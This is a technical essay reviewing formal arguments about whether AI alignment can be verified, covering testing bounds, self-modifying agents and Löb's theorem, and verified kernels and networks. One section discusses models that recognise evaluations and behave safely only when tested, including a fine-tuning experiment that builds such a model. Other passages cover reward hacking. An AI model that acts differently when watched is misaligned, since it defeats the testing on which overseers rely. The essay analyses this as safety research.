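This shows only that this method is imprecise, although Agarwal presents it as confirmation of the trilemma. Each of the 32 units switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines cut a square into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece the output is a linear function, which is lowest at a corner, so an exact check of this network is easy. The network also got only 95 per cent of a grid of points right, so it may break the rule somewhere in the square. If it does, the method was correct not to certify it.

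The trilemma rests on two theorems. The first is that a sound and complete verifier cannot be tractable. For simple networks, this follows from the result of Katz and colleagues if P ≠ NP. The second is that a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. Agarwal argues that the second would hold even if P equalled NP, because a fast verifier would still lack information. It could test only finitely many inputs, and a misaligned system might differ from an aligned one only on the untested ones.

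Her example is a classifier with one parameter, a threshold θ. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95 per cent of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. A classifier with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but their outputs differ only for inputs between those two numbers. If a verifier tests only the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, both classifiers output 1 every time, so it must give both the same verdict. The verifier is therefore unsound if it approves them and incomplete if it rejects them.

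More tests shrink the gap but don't close it. The n test points divide the range into n + 1 pieces, at least one of which has a length of 1/(n + 1) or more. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds is in the middle of that piece. The tests cannot show which side of the boundary a threshold in the piece is on, so a sound verifier has to reject every threshold in the piece. The aligned ones fill half of it, a length of at least 1/(2(n + 1)). This minimum is 0.05 with nine tests, and reducing it to 0.001 takes 499 tests.

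This bound assumes the tester chooses the points without regard to the boundary. In the example, everyone knows the boundary is 0.05, so a single test at x = 0.05 is enough, because the output is 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05. The only aligned classifier this test rejects is the one with θ equal to 0.05. Even a tester who does not know the boundary can do better by choosing each point based on the previous result, which halves the range of possible thresholds each time. Nine tests then narrow θ to an interval of length 1/512.

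Reading θ is even simpler. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, including its parameters, but the verifier in the proof of her second theorem uses only the system's outputs on test inputs. A verifier that compares θ with 0.05 needs one step and is always correct, so it is sound, complete and tractable for this family of classifiers.

The second theorem holds for an outside tester who can only send inputs and see outputs, provided that for any finite set of tests some aligned system and some misaligned system give the same results. If the verifier may inspect the parameters, only the first theorem still applies. The trilemma still holds for simple networks as a class, because a verifier with all three properties would solve satisfiability quickly. But this argument depends on P ≠ NP, so the claim of two independent barriers fails. If P equalled NP, a verifier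 that read the parameters could have all three properties for these networks and the kind of rule that Katz and colleagues studied.

In practice, access to the parameters helps much less than in the example. Nobody knows how to tell from the billions of numbers in a language model whether it will ever give harmful advice. Developers have these numbers but still rely mostly on tests.

### What clean tests can establish

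If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses, and testers pick n uses independently at random, the chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If p were higher, the chance would be lower still. Statisticians therefore take 3/n as the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure.

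After 3,000 clean tests, the bound on the failure rate is one in a thousand. The true rate may be zero, but the tests are also compatible with a million failures in a billion uses. Reducing the bound to one in a billion takes three billion clean tests. This is feasible for software that makes 1,000 decisions a second, which reaches three billion in 35 days, but not when each test is a week-long project for an AI agent.

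The tests must also be a random sample of real use, which is the harder condition to meet. Thirty questions, each reworded in a hundred ways, make 3,000 tests, but these are not independent, because a system that handles one wording well will probably handle the others. Users also make requests that the testers never considered, and some users look for failures on purpose. A model that fails on one prompt in a million has a 99.7 per cent chance of passing 3,000 random tests. If someone finds a prompt that causes a failure and posts it online, the failure rate in use can rise far above one in a million.

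### Models that can recognise a test

The bound also no longer holds if a model behaves differently when it can detect a test. Suppose one chatbot always refuses dangerous requests, and another refuses them only when something in the conversation indicates a test. If that sign is reliable, both chatbots give testers the same transcripts, and no analysis of the transcripts can tell them apart.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, generalises this point. A model's behaviour may depend on the conversation so far and on a signal correlated with being tested, but the tester sees only behaviour, in finitely many kinds of conversation. Passing the tests therefore shows only that the model belongs to a class of models that all comply under those tests, some of which may behave differently elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro used ordinary fine-tuning to train a small language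 model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply whenever the prompt openly signalled an evaluation. Its behaviour changed when the prompt only implied that purpose. The experiment shows, as intended, that such models can exist, but not that they arise by accident.

Finite tests cannot single out one model, even without a signal that distinguishes tests from real use, because two models may differ on an input that nobody tried. Random sampling still limits how often they can differ in real use. The signal removes this limit because behaviour in tests is no longer a sample of behaviour in use.

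How serious this is depends on how reliable the signal is. Santos-Grueiro's definition of awareness includes any correlation, however weak, but a model with only a weak signal can't hide much misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it detects no test, and it fails to detect 1 per cent of tests. Then 300 tests have a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. To stay hidden through many tests, a model must recognise almost all of them or misbehave only rarely in real use.

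There is some evidence that current models respond to such signals. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues fine-tuned models on texts describing evaluation procedures. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that knowing about tests can make a model look safer, though it falls far short of showing that a model can recognise every test. Testers can make the signal less reliable by replaying real conversations. Santos-Grueiro thinks they will also need information beyond inputs and outputs, such as what happens inside the model.

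### Yao's "Alignment Trap"

Yao (2025) makes a much stronger claim in *The Alignment Trap*, that five independent mathematical proofs confirm that machine learning cannot produce perfectly safe AI. The most solid proof is about how hard it is to check safety. It considers a system that reads m bits and acts unsafely whenever a certain formula is false for those bits, so the system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2ᵐ inputs. Establishing this is coNP-complete, meaning it is as hard as showing that a formula can't be satisfied.

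Yao then allows for a small error rate. If the formula is false for any input, the system fails on at least one input in 2ᵐ, so the problem stays equally hard for any tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ. Yao expects society to demand a failure rate of at most one in a billion from powerful AI, and claims the problem remains as hard at this tolerance for any sufficiently complex system.

The theorem covers a tolerance of one in a billion only for systems that read at most 29 bits, because the tolerance must be less than 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of bits. Such a system has at most about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer can check them one by one. For a system that reads more bits, three billion random tests without a failure would establish the same tolerance with 95 per cent confidence, as long as the tests resemble real use.

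Another of the five proofs is supposed to show that safe systems are infinitely rare, so that someone who picked a neural network's parameters at random would have no chance of getting a robustly safe one. It relies on an assumption that each network has a safety margin that changes continuously with the parameters, and on a claim that an arbitrarily small change can push any safe network below the required margin. The claim contradicts the assumption, because if the margin changes continuously, a network with some margin to spare stays safe under all sufficiently small changes. In Agarwal's example, the aligned thresholds fill 5 per cent of the range. Yao also drew 50,000 simple policies at random, and a small but nonzero share of them, 186 or 0.372 per cent, had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1 per cent.

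A related calculation counts all the ways to assign a yes or a no to every m-bit input and assumes that exactly one of them is safe. With four bits, one system in 65,536 is safe, and the share shrinks extremely fast as m grows. But most requests to an assistant have many acceptable answers, and developers don't choose systems at random. People can write programs that sort lists, for example, even though hardly any random program does so.

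Yao defends the focus on worst cases by arguing that a capable AI will look for unusual situations and exploit them. This is a good reason to worry about the worst input a given system could meet. But the theorems about computing time concern the system that is hardest to verify, and developers have some choice about which systems they build.

### The cost of agreeing on what to want

All these results take the requirement as given. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much communication it takes to arrive at one. In the model, N agents, some of them human, must agree on M objectives, meaning that their views on each objective must end up within ε of one another with probability at least 1 − δ. Nayebi proves that once M or N is large enough, even agents with unlimited computing power must exchange a substantial amount of information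 to agree.

In an earlier version, Nayebi's *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), the minimum number of bits grows in proportion to MN² log(1/ε) for tasks that Nayebi constructed to be hard. Doubling the number of objectives (M) doubles the communication needed, and doubling the number of agents (N) quadruples it. For one person and one AI with 1,000 objectives and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 40,000 bits, or about two pages of text, ignoring a constant factor. For eight billion people, it gives more than 10²⁰ bits for each objective.

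The result depends on assuming that every agent must agree with every other on every objective. No developer attempts this, and companies instead write rules or train models on the judgements of a limited number of people, which takes far fewer resources but leaves everyone else without a say. The bound is polynomial, so even universal agreement would count as tractable in the technical sense, though it would take more resources than anyone has. Real tasks may be easier than the ones constructed for the proof.

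Nayebi's second result is about reward hacking, which is when a system scores well on its developers' measure of success without doing what they want. When there are very many possible situations and only finitely many samples, the samples will include too few of the rare situations in which mistakes do serious harm. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is inevitable under these conditions. They hold for every real system, but a lack of samples doesn't determine what a system will do, since neural networks often handle unfamiliar situations correctly.

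Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the situations where safety matters most, and the 3/n bound shows how many tests this can save. Suppose one request in a million concerns dangerous pathogens. Three million random tests would include only about three such requests. If testers instead draw 3,000 tests from these requests alone and see no failure, the bound on the failure rate among them is one in a thousand. Failures of this kind then occur in at most one in a billion of all uses, provided such requests stay equally rare. The method works only for dangers that someone has already thought of.

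## Arguments from systems that change and values that resist definition

A proof that a program meets a requirement covers only that program. If an AI rewrites its own code or builds a more capable successor, people need to know that the new version will also meet the requirement, and they may not be able to examine every version. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as a problem of delegation. An agent, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, decides exactly what its successor will look like, but the successor is much more intelligent than the agent. Even a well-meaning successor might fail to serve the first agent's goal.

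### Why an agent can't just trust its own proofs

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action is safe, and it has to decide whether to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. Because the successor will act only on proofs, the agent could approve it by showing that whatever the successor proves is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found that the most straightforward version of such an agent can't show this, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

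Let T be a system of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. Write T ⊢ P if T proves the statement P, and write □P for the statement "T proves P", which T can itself express. Löb's theorem is:

If T ⊢ (□P → P), then T ⊢ P.

T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only when it can prove P anyway. This is odd because people who rely on T believe that sentence for every P. If P is "0 = 1", the sentence means that T never proves 0 = 1, so T can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. Gödel had already proved this special case.

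The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence.

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T also proves "if T proves L, then P", which is what L amounts to. T can also check its own proof of L, so it proves "T proves L". Together these give a proof of P.
2. T can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so T proves □L → □P.
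3. Now suppose that T proves □P → P, as the theorem requires. Combined with step 2, this gives a proof of □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L. By step 1, T proves P.

For the agent, P is "action b is safe". The agent can read the successor's code and prove that the successor won't do b unless T proves that b is safe. To conclude that b is safe, the agent also needs □P → P, but T can prove this only if it can already prove that b is safe. The agent would therefore have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe in advance. That defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor, which is to find actions that the first agent can't foresee.

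Adding the missing principle to T as an axiom would make things worse. If T contained □P → P for every P, by Löb's theorem it would prove every P, including "draining the reactor's coolant is safe".

The agent could instead reason in a stronger system, T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true. It can then approve a successor that reasons in T. But that successor can approve only one that reasons in a still weaker system, and so on. If the first agent starts with ten such axioms, each added on top of the last, none are left after ten generations.

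*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same difficulty outside arithmetic, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model rational agents. These logics become inconsistent once they can express sentences about themselves. The paper proposes two replacements that avoid the problem.

### Partial answers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify switching on the next, and none reasons in a system weaker than a chosen minimum. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) calls these constructions clever but nonstandard, and suggests the simpler approach of letting the second agent think but not act. The second agent can then hand over its proof that b is safe, and the first can confirm this by checking the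 proof line by line, without needing a general principle about proofs. For a system that modifies itself, this could mean putting part of its code off limits.

Trusting successors too easily causes a different problem. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, but may leave the job to a successor if it can prove that the successor will get it done. If every agent in an endless line does this, none of them ever presses the button. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* calls this the procrastination paradox. In the model it studies, simple designs either put off an important task forever or can't justify even obviously safe changes to their own code.

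Probabilities allow a milder form of trust. A logical inductor is a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. *Logical Induction* (2016) proves, roughly, that if such a procedure is given the assumption that it will later assign a statement a probability above 95 per cent, the probability it now assigns under that assumption is at least 95 per cent, even if its current probability without the assumption is low.

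This trust can't be exact. Consider a sentence φ that is equivalent to "the future probability of φ will be below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, then φ is false, so anyone who knows this should give φ a probability of about 0, not 0.5. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore states the theorem using future probabilities only to limited precision.

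Logical induction advances the theory of self-trust, but it is a theory of belief and gives no formal guarantee about actions. Its guarantees about beliefs hold only in the long run. Small risks also add up over many successors, as do the risks from errors in a world model.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had already designed a system that may rewrite any part of itself, provided it first proves that the rewrite is worthwhile. It starts with one program that acts in the world and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the total expected reward over the rest of its lifetime. The proof searcher proposes rewrites and tries to prove, for each one, that making it now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. When a proof succeeds, the machine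 makes the change.

A system that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so a valid proof that a rewrite is better than leaving the code alone also shows that it is better than waiting for any alternative. Schmidhuber therefore calls the change globally optimal relative to the axioms and the initial search method.

The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, and Schmidhuber notes that in some contrived environments it would never find a rewrite it could prove useful. He isn't worried, because humans couldn't do much either if no proof existed. He dismisses the problem too easily, since people often adopt improvements on good evidence without a proof. Löb's theorem also makes it harder for the machine to replace its proof searcher. The machine must prove something about the rewrites that the new searcher will choose, and it can't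 simply argue that they will be good because the new searcher will have proved them good.

Even a working Gödel machine would be proved useful only as measured by its reward, so the guarantee is limited by how well that reward describes what people want.

Current self-improving systems don't use such proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, describes coding agents that edit their own code and favour the changes that do best on software engineering tests. The paper reports that an agent's test score is a poor guide to how well the agents descended from it will do, so evidence about one version may be of little use in judging later ones.

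### Can anyone certify a system that keeps changing?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. He models self-modification as an update rule that turns each version of a program into the next. His theorem covers rules that make at least one safe program unsafe and that meet some technical conditions. For any such rule, no procedure can determine for every program whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem, because whether a program keeps its status under the update is a property of what the program does.

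The theorem is correct, but Gumbau Mezquita infers from it that no procedure can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if the current one is known to be. His example contradicts this. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes its answers to every input except 0, so no updated program is safe. It is hard to find out whether the current version is safe, but anyone who knows that it is can tell without any computation that the next one won't be.

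The inference does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it never deletes a file, and each update produces a program that runs the old version on input 0 and deletes a file if that run finishes. The old version may be harmless, but predicting whether its successor will delete a file can be as hard as the halting problem. So no method works for all update rules, but developers can choose which rule to use.

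We can prove some things about a program even if its behaviour never stops changing. For example, the nth version of a program might print the number n, write version n + 1 and do nothing else. Each version behaves differently, yet it is easy to prove that none of them deletes a file.

A more useful design would have a fixed checker that accepts a new version only with a proof that the version meets the requirement and leaves the checker in place. If the first version meets the requirement and the checker is sound, then by induction every later version meets it too. Undecidability means the checker will reject some safe changes, but it does not make the checker accept unsafe ones.

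Löb's theorem doesn't block this design either, because the system never has to prove that the checker is sound. The designers assume this, much as they assume that the hardware works, and each proof concerns only one new version of the system. The theorem becomes an obstacle if the system tries to replace the checker with a more powerful one. Defenders of the research on Löb's theorem would say that this is the interesting case, because a distant successor may work on principles that neither people nor the first AI understand, and someone will want a general reason to trust it. How far an AI could improve while keeping the same checker is an open question.

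Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting an AI to a fixed set of permitted changes can avoid his theorem, though the AI gives up some self-improvement. He is more doubtful of designs that demand a proof for each change, because checking each new version has no general guarantee of success. But if a check fails, the old version keeps running, so the failure holds back progress without making the system less safe.

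He also rejects having one AI supervise another. He argues that a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be general and self-modifying, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This doesn't apply to proof checking, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A small program that never changes can check proofs about a far larger program, so the chain can end there. Gumbau Mezquita's more practical warning is that if a new version starts work before the checker has finished, nobody yet knows whether it is safe. Making it wait would solve this, but developers in a hurry may not want to.

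### Drift and Ashby's law

A code checker does not control everything that an AI's factories, mines and power stations do to the world. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, argue that any AI able to maintain and reproduce its own machinery would eventually make the Earth unfit for people, which they call substrate-needs convergence.

Landry and Ellen start from the fact that the parts of such a system vary as they wear out, learn and get replaced. Parts whose effects help them survive and spread will become more common, even if nobody designed them to. Machines also need different conditions from people. They don't need breathable air or fresh water, they can run at temperatures that would kill a person, and oxygen and moisture corrode them. They argue that, over time, selection favours machinery that changes its surroundings to suit itself,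 and that no control system can detect and correct all of these effects.

Biologists understand the selection step well. If things vary, pass on their differences and reproduce at different rates because of them, the successful variants spread. Landry and Ellen need to establish that AI would meet these conditions. Machines can copy software far more exactly than animals copy genes. With a good 256-bit checksum, for example, the chance of a random copying error going unnoticed is only about one in 10⁷⁷. Exact copying doesn't prevent variation from learning or physical wear, so some drift remains possible. But Landry and Ellen have not proved that drift would happen faster than it could be corrected. Nor have they shown how long it would take, which matters because a danger that develops over a million years calls for a different response from one that develops over fifty.

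To argue that correction must fail, they appeal to the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in the 1950s. The law concerns a controller that responds to disturbances to limit the range of outcomes. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Each outcome can then result from at most one disturbance per response, or at most R disturbances in total. The controller must therefore allow at least D/R different outcomes. With six disturbances and two responses, it must allow at least three.

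This is a theorem, and people apply it to AI because the world can disturb a system in vastly more ways than any controller can respond. But because of the assumption about different outcomes, the law limits control only over the differences that matter for the requirement. A thermostat has only two responses, on and off, yet it keeps a room comfortable through countless kinds of weather, because most differences in the weather don't affect the room's temperature. An off switch has one response and stops a machine from almost any state.

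Keeping the Earth habitable means controlling much more than the temperature of one room, so Landry and Ellen may be right that the task is too large for any controller. But Ashby's law alone doesn't prove this. To prove it, they would have to count the disturbances that threaten people and the responses available to the controller, and show that there are too few responses. Their argument gives a reason to worry about self-sustaining machinery, especially if people can no longer switch it off, but its conclusion is an unproven forecast.

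### What to align an AI with

A fixed checker also needs a fixed requirement, and Großmann doubts that anyone can define one that deserves to be called "alignment". He claims that alignment is not well defined, that people can't guarantee it in general even where they can define it, and that aligning each AI system would still not make society safe.

Großmann begins his discussion of definition by warning against judging alignment by results. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer in 2000, and transformers later severely harmed society. The AI would have done nothing wrong by the standards of 2000, but someone judging by results would call it misaligned. Courts avoid this mistake in negligence cases by asking what a person could have known at the time. Großmann similarly wants people to set the target for alignment in advance.

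But fixing it requires someone to decide whose values count, find out what those people want, and predict the results of actions. In another of his examples, an AI helps a drug company improve the way a protein binds to its target. This seems harmless, but the same knowledge would become dangerous if a new pathogen appeared that relied on a closely related interaction. The right answer to the company's request may then change even though its values haven't.

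The AI itself can also move the target, which Großmann calls performative target shift. If an AI's task is to act in ways that people approve of, it can succeed by changing what they approve of, and a proof that it always wins their approval would not rule this out. This is the best of his arguments about definition, because it applies even if everyone today agrees on what they want and states it exactly.

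He also cites Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist who in 2018 applied impossibility theorems from ethics to AI. These theorems show that some sets of plausible moral judgements are inconsistent. A well-known example from population ethics compares three worlds. Each person's wellbeing is given as a number, and a life above zero is worth living.

| World | People and their wellbeing |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
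| B | 1,000 people at 101 and 99,000 at 1 |
| C | 100,000 people at 3 |

B seems better than A, because the original thousand are better off and everyone else has a life worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same number of people, more wellbeing in total and no inequality. Yet many people find A better than C, since they prefer a thousand excellent lives to a huge number barely worth living. An AI that gives every outcome a score can't match these circular judgements, because A would have to score both lower and higher than C.

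Eckersley concluded that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not maximise a single, exact objective. He suggested that they should be uncertain about the objective, perhaps by spreading their probability over several rankings. In the example, every ranking violates at least one of the three judgements, so the probabilities the AI gives to each judgement being wrong must add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must therefore be a third or more.

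This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to rank all possible futures. It matters much less for an AI that books train tickets, since it never has to choose between populations. Some philosophers avoid the contradiction by giving up one of the judgements, most often the preference for A over C, though it's hard to imagine everyone agreeing.

### Guarantees in an open world

Großmann's claim that alignment isn't solvable relies partly on worst-case theorems about verifying systems such as neural networks and transformers. He adds that monitoring an AI while it runs also has limits, citing work by Ball and colleagues, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. Like the verification theorems, this result shows only that some models have this property.

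His more practical objection is that useful and harmful knowledge overlap. Suppose a user asks a model to write a secure chat program, but the model must never help anyone attack software. The model detects an undiscovered flaw in a popular encryption library and writes unusual code to avoid it. The code is what the user wanted, but an expert who reads it might work out where the flaw is. A rule forbidding this would probably make the model worse at writing secure software.

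Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals may be achievable under restricted conditions. His claim is about guarantees for open-ended use, so it is much weaker than his paper's title suggests.

He then argues that society could still suffer even if every AI system met its specification. A police force that sends more officers to an area will observe more crime there. If software uses those observations to decide where to send officers next, it may keep sending more to the same area, even if it accurately records what they see. Similarly, an AI might give hackers a series of explanations of an unfamiliar computer system, each permissible on its own, that together enable an attack they would otherwise have abandoned.

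Groups of AI systems raise the same problem. Großmann describes an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. He notes that none of the studies he cites established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. But no experiment is needed to show that sensible individual rules can produce a bad result together. Two delivery robots that always give way to each other will block a corridor forever if they meet.

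Engineers deal with this by writing a specification for the pair, for example that one of them must eventually get through. That is harder with millions of systems and people, but it means Großmann's third claim depends partly on how "aligned" is defined. If it means obeying a rule about one's own outputs, alignment is not enough. If it means acting as the relevant people intend, an AI that foresaw the runaway policing and went ahead anyway would not be aligned. An AI that could not foresee it would still do the harm, so that part of his claim holds under either definition.

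### Fair process and narrow requirements

The philosophers Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling accept that people will go on disagreeing about values. According to Großmann, they propose aligning AI with principles that result from a fair process, instead of looking for one correct set of values. He finds this more plausible but objects that people must then define a fair process.

That problem is more familiar. People who disagree deeply about abortion or taxes often accept the result of the same election. Being able to change the principles later also helps when values change, provided the AI hasn't distorted the process. But a fair process doesn't produce a specification. If it results in the principle that AI should treat people with respect, someone still has to turn that into a statement precise enough for a proof.

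People can avoid much of this difficulty by setting narrower requirements. For example, a biology laboratory might require that its DNA synthesiser never produce any sequence on a list of known pathogens. People can agree on this rule without a theory of value, since those with very different moral views all want to prevent a deadly pandemic. The rule also avoids Eckersley's problem, because it divides actions into permitted and forbidden without ranking every possible world.

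Großmann replies that this assumes people can identify catastrophes in advance, whereas in a complex society small changes may combine in ways that nobody foresees. He is right that no list will cover everything, but a guarantee against one known catastrophe is valuable even if others remain. A harder problem is that the rule may not prevent the catastrophe people have in mind. A synthesiser could obey it and still produce a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. The rule "Never cause a pandemic" would cover that case, but proving that a system obeys it would require an accurate account of how new organisms spread and make people ill.

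## What has been proved about working systems, and what developers offer instead

Proving that a program meets a requirement is slow, but people have done it for some important programs. These proofs give an idea of how large a system can be before the work becomes impractical, and of what people have to take on trust even after a proof.

### A verified operating-system kernel

The Linux verifier described earlier checks small programs that users load into the kernel, but not the kernel itself. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a proof about a whole kernel, seL4. It is a microkernel, which does a few basic jobs, such as protecting memory and passing messages between programs, and leaves the rest to ordinary programs.

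In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) specified what the kernel should do in response to every request or interruption, and proved that the C program always does it, so the kernel never crashes or performs an unsafe operation. They first proved that a detailed design follows the specification, and then that the C program follows the design.

About 80 per cent of what they had to prove concerned invariants, which are facts that must stay true as the kernel runs. For example, the kernel may keep a queue of waiting programs in which each entry points to the next and previous ones, and these pointers must always match. The whole kernel has to be checked, not just the code that edits the queue, because any other part might overwrite a pointer by accident. With m functions and k invariants there are up to m × k combinations to check, so doubling both can quadruple the work.

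According to the research group Trustworthy Systems, the proof covers 7,500 lines of C and is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of program. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including the design of the kernel and a lot of new research. At the same rate, a program of a million lines would take more than 3,000 person-years.

The proof also depends on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists. The researchers assume that the hardware works, that about 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct, and that 1,200 lines of start-up code have loaded the kernel properly. They also assume that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. Their proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in their model of the hardware, so one program might still learn something about another by timing it. On processors where a separate tool checks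 the compiler's output, they no longer have to trust the compiler to translate the C program into machine instructions correctly.

A short list of assumptions is much easier to examine than thousands of lines of code, and there is evidence that proofs like this one prevent bugs. The seL4 project cites a study in which researchers used six years of computing time to look for inputs that made CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, produce wrong code. They found none, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested. seL4 also withstood sustained attacks by professional testers in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, whose test vehicles included a manned helicopter.

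A verified kernel such as seL4 could help contain an AI by keeping it away from other programs and their data. But the specification covers only the kernel. If the AI is allowed to send messages to people, seL4 will deliver them correctly regardless of their content.

### Verifying neural networks

Researchers try to prove that a neural network's outputs stay within limits for a whole range of inputs. They can't compare the network with a design, because nobody wrote the instructions inside it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly competition in which researchers have compared their proof tools since 2020.

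The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, improves on interval bound propagation, the method Agarwal tried. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) − x/2 for x between −1 and 1. Interval bounds put max(0, x) between 0 and 1 and x/2 between −0.5 and 0.5, so the result could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. α,β-CROWN uses straight-line bounds that depend on x. On this range, max(0, x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2 or below the line x/2. Subtracting x/2 from each gives an upper bound of 0.5 and a lower bound of 0, which are the true limits.

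In larger networks the lines are only approximate. If they don't settle the question, the tool picks a unit and analyzes two cases separately, one where the unit is on and one where it is off, which makes the bounds tighter in each. Every split can double the number of cases, so this can still take exponential time, as expected for an NP-complete problem.

In 2026 the main part of the competition had 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN proved the required property in 1,982 of them and found a violation in 1,182, so it settled about 94 per cent within the time limits. The participants voted on which sets of problems to include, so this figure isn't a success rate for networks in general.

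The problems vary a lot in size. One set comes from 45 small networks, each with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The largest network classifies images and has 138 million parameters. The two transformers, also image classifiers, have at most 76,000 parameters each, because their designers made them shallow and narrow so that the tools could handle them.

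OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, about 1,300 times as many as the largest network in the competition and more than two million times as many as the transformers. Developers now rarely publish the size of their best models, but the gap has probably not shrunk.

The properties are also much simpler than alignment. For the transformers, the tool has to show that the network gives a picture the same label if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 of its range. Such a proof does not cover other pictures, or show whether the network can be trusted with a picture that nobody has labelled. The two transformers label only about 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly.

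One set of problems does concern chatbots. Its networks must recognise, for instance, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a human, however the user words it. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters then labels the list. The researchers reword a sentence in many ways, draw a box around the resulting lists, and ask for a proof that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. The proof doesn't cover the language model, which may turn a new wording into a list outside the box.

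Making networks easier to verify also lowers their accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe a classifier that its developers trained to give provable results. It labels 84 per cent of test pictures correctly, and for 66 per cent there is a proof that changes of up to 2/255 don't affect the correct label. When the developers trained the same design to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, these figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent.

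The tools make mistakes. The organisers recorded one answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid example of a violation. Many tools also treat numbers as exact, but computers round them, so a proof may be wrong about an input very close to the limit. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

### Using what is inside the network

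A proof can be much shorter if someone understands how the network works. Jason Gross and colleagues used this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a network's parameters compute. They trained 151 very small transformers to find the largest number in a short list, and proved lower bounds on each one's accuracy.

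One way to prove this is to try every list. With four numbers from 0 to 63 there are about 17 million lists, which is manageable, but with ten numbers there are more than 10¹⁸. The transformers do the task by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output. Someone who knows this can instead check that the larger number in each pair always gets enough extra attention, which means checking only 2,016 pairs however long the list is, and then check that copying works for each number.

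No explanation accounts for everything in the parameters, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts combine in the worst possible way. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.8, and ten unexplained parts could each reduce the lead by up to 0.1. Their effects would probably partly cancel out, but a proof that can't rule out the worst case has to allow for a loss of 1.0, and so fails. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of unexplained error as a key obstacle. It would presumably be far worse in a large language model, whose behaviour people understand only in fragments.

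### Replacing the network with a program

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro would avoid most of this difficulty by not running the network. They expect that language models are too messy to verify, and suggest using neural networks to discover knowledge and methods, then having an AI rewrite these as an ordinary program with a proof that it meets a human specification. They argue that neural networks are good at learning, but that a conventional program should be able to carry out what they learn just as efficiently.

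Proof-carrying code is a program that comes with its own proof. The recipient has to trust only the proof checker, and one that covers mainstream mathematics is only 300 lines long. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building checkers into hardware, so that advanced chips would run only programs with a valid proof, and machines that make DNA would fill only orders with one. They think the same approach could protect nuclear weapons and power systems from an untrusted AI.

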